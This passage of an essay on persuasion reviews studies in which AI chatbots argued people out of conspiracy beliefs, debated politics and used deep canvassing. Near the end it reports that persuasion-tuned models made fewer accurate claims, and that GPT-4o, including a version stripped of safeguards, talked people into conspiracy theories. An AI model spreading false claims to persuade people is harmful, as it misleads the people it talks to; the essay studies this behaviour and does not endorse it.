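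The results varied widely. Checking a theory's specific claims, such as its dates and numbers, tended to work better than ridicule or general lessons in skepticism. Giving another explanation of the event also helped. Arguments had larger effects when they addressed the belief the researchers measured, so a rebuttal of vaccine myths would probably do little to change a belief about government surveillance. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many ways. Many had too few participants or a high risk of bias, and most measured belief only immediately afterwards.

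If specific rebuttals work best, the ideal rebuttal would answer a particular believer's reasons, which is hard to do in a leaflet. In "Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI" (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested such rebuttals on 2,190 Americans, using the language model GPT-4 Turbo. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The model then argued against it in three rounds of written conversation. A believer who says that burning jet fuel can't melt steel, for example, can learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. People in the comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated.

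Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In the first experiment, about 27 percent of the believers who discussed their theory stopped believing it, ending below the middle of the scale, compared with about 2 percent of the comparison group. That share is far larger than in most persuasion experiments, and most of the others who discussed their theory believed it somewhat less firmly.

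The conversations might have worked for reasons other than the evidence. People may trust a machine because it seems neutral, or may find it easier to concede to something that won't gloat. Later experiments tested some of these explanations. In "Just the Facts" (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions. The conversations remained effective under most instructions, but had little or no effect when the model had to persuade without facts and evidence. In another 2025 experiment, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of 955 participants they were talking to a human expert and others they were talking to an AI. Both groups lost confidence in their beliefs, with no significant difference between them.

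These results suggest that the main obstacle was generic rebuttals that didn't address the believer's reasons. Distrust of human critics seems to matter less here, at least when the critic is a supposed expert whom the believer has never met. The social risk of conceding is harder to rule out as an obstacle, because conceding to an anonymous stranger carries very little risk. Conceding to a brother-in-law at dinner, or to fellow members of a movement, may be much riskier.

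Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested the APA essay's idea that a contest makes people defensive. They assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on a political issue, most of them with an AI chatbot that took the other side. People who defended their own view to the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended theirs in an essay (by 0.43 standard deviations), though this estimate is imprecise because only 58 people wrote essays. Among those who defended their own view, an adversarial debate did not make people significantly more hostile to opponents than a friendly discussion did, although the researchers had expected it to.

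Participants who had to argue against their own view changed their opinions less than those who defended it. This seems to conflict with Lycan's experience of playing a dualist, but he already knew the subject well and spent a whole term on it, whereas these participants had to invent a case on the spot.

An AI model can also use the canvassers' methods. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* describes an experiment in which 1,108 Americans talked to a model either about immigration, in the style of deep canvassing, or about smartphones. It reports less prejudice after the conversations about immigration, which again suggests the technique doesn't depend on a human visitor.

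### Good reasons and other means

None of these effects shows by itself that people had good reasons to change their minds. Senator Paul's article shifted its readers' views even though, in Coppock's opinion, it gave no strong evidence for its claims. A moving story about one immigrant may correct a listener's false picture of immigrants, but it is weak evidence about what immigration policy should be.

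Arguers can also choose premises to suit the listener. Scientific American recommends putting an argument in terms of the listener's values, for example by talking about liberty to parents who object to compulsory vaccination. This is fair if the argument follows from those values, but someone who invents a connection to liberty that they don't believe exists is only looking for something that will persuade the listener.

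Researchers can tell good persuasion from bad by comparing how often a method persuades people of true claims and of false ones. In the Linda puzzle, the same argument persuaded 42 percent of people when it was valid and about 4 percent when it wasn't. If those rates held generally, being persuaded would favour the conclusion by a likelihood ratio of about 11. A method that persuaded people equally often of true and false claims would have a ratio of 1, as in Scott Alexander's experience with books on ancient history.

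A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims made by the model that argued against conspiracy theories and found that 127 were true and one was misleading. When participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, their belief in it did not fall. But the researchers had asked the model to argue against theories that are nearly all false, so the facts usually supported its position.

In "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence" (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring messages to personal details such as age and party made little difference, though this is different from answering the reasons someone has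 given. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Listeners respond to apparent evidence but can't check most of it in a short conversation, so they may be reasoning sensibly from false premises.

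In "Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies" (2026), Costello, Pennycook, Rand and others had 2,724 Americans each talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for or against the theory. A version without its usual safeguards was as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. In that setting, being persuaded was almost no evidence of whether the theory was true. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A later conversation that corrected the false claims also reversed the new beliefs.

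Ruth could probably persuade Tom faster by telling him that the letting agent had confirmed the number of keys, even if she had never phoned. If the landlord did come in, Tom would then believe something true for a false reason. Once he spoke to the agent himself, he would be justified in dropping that belief and in trusting Ruth less about the window and the car.
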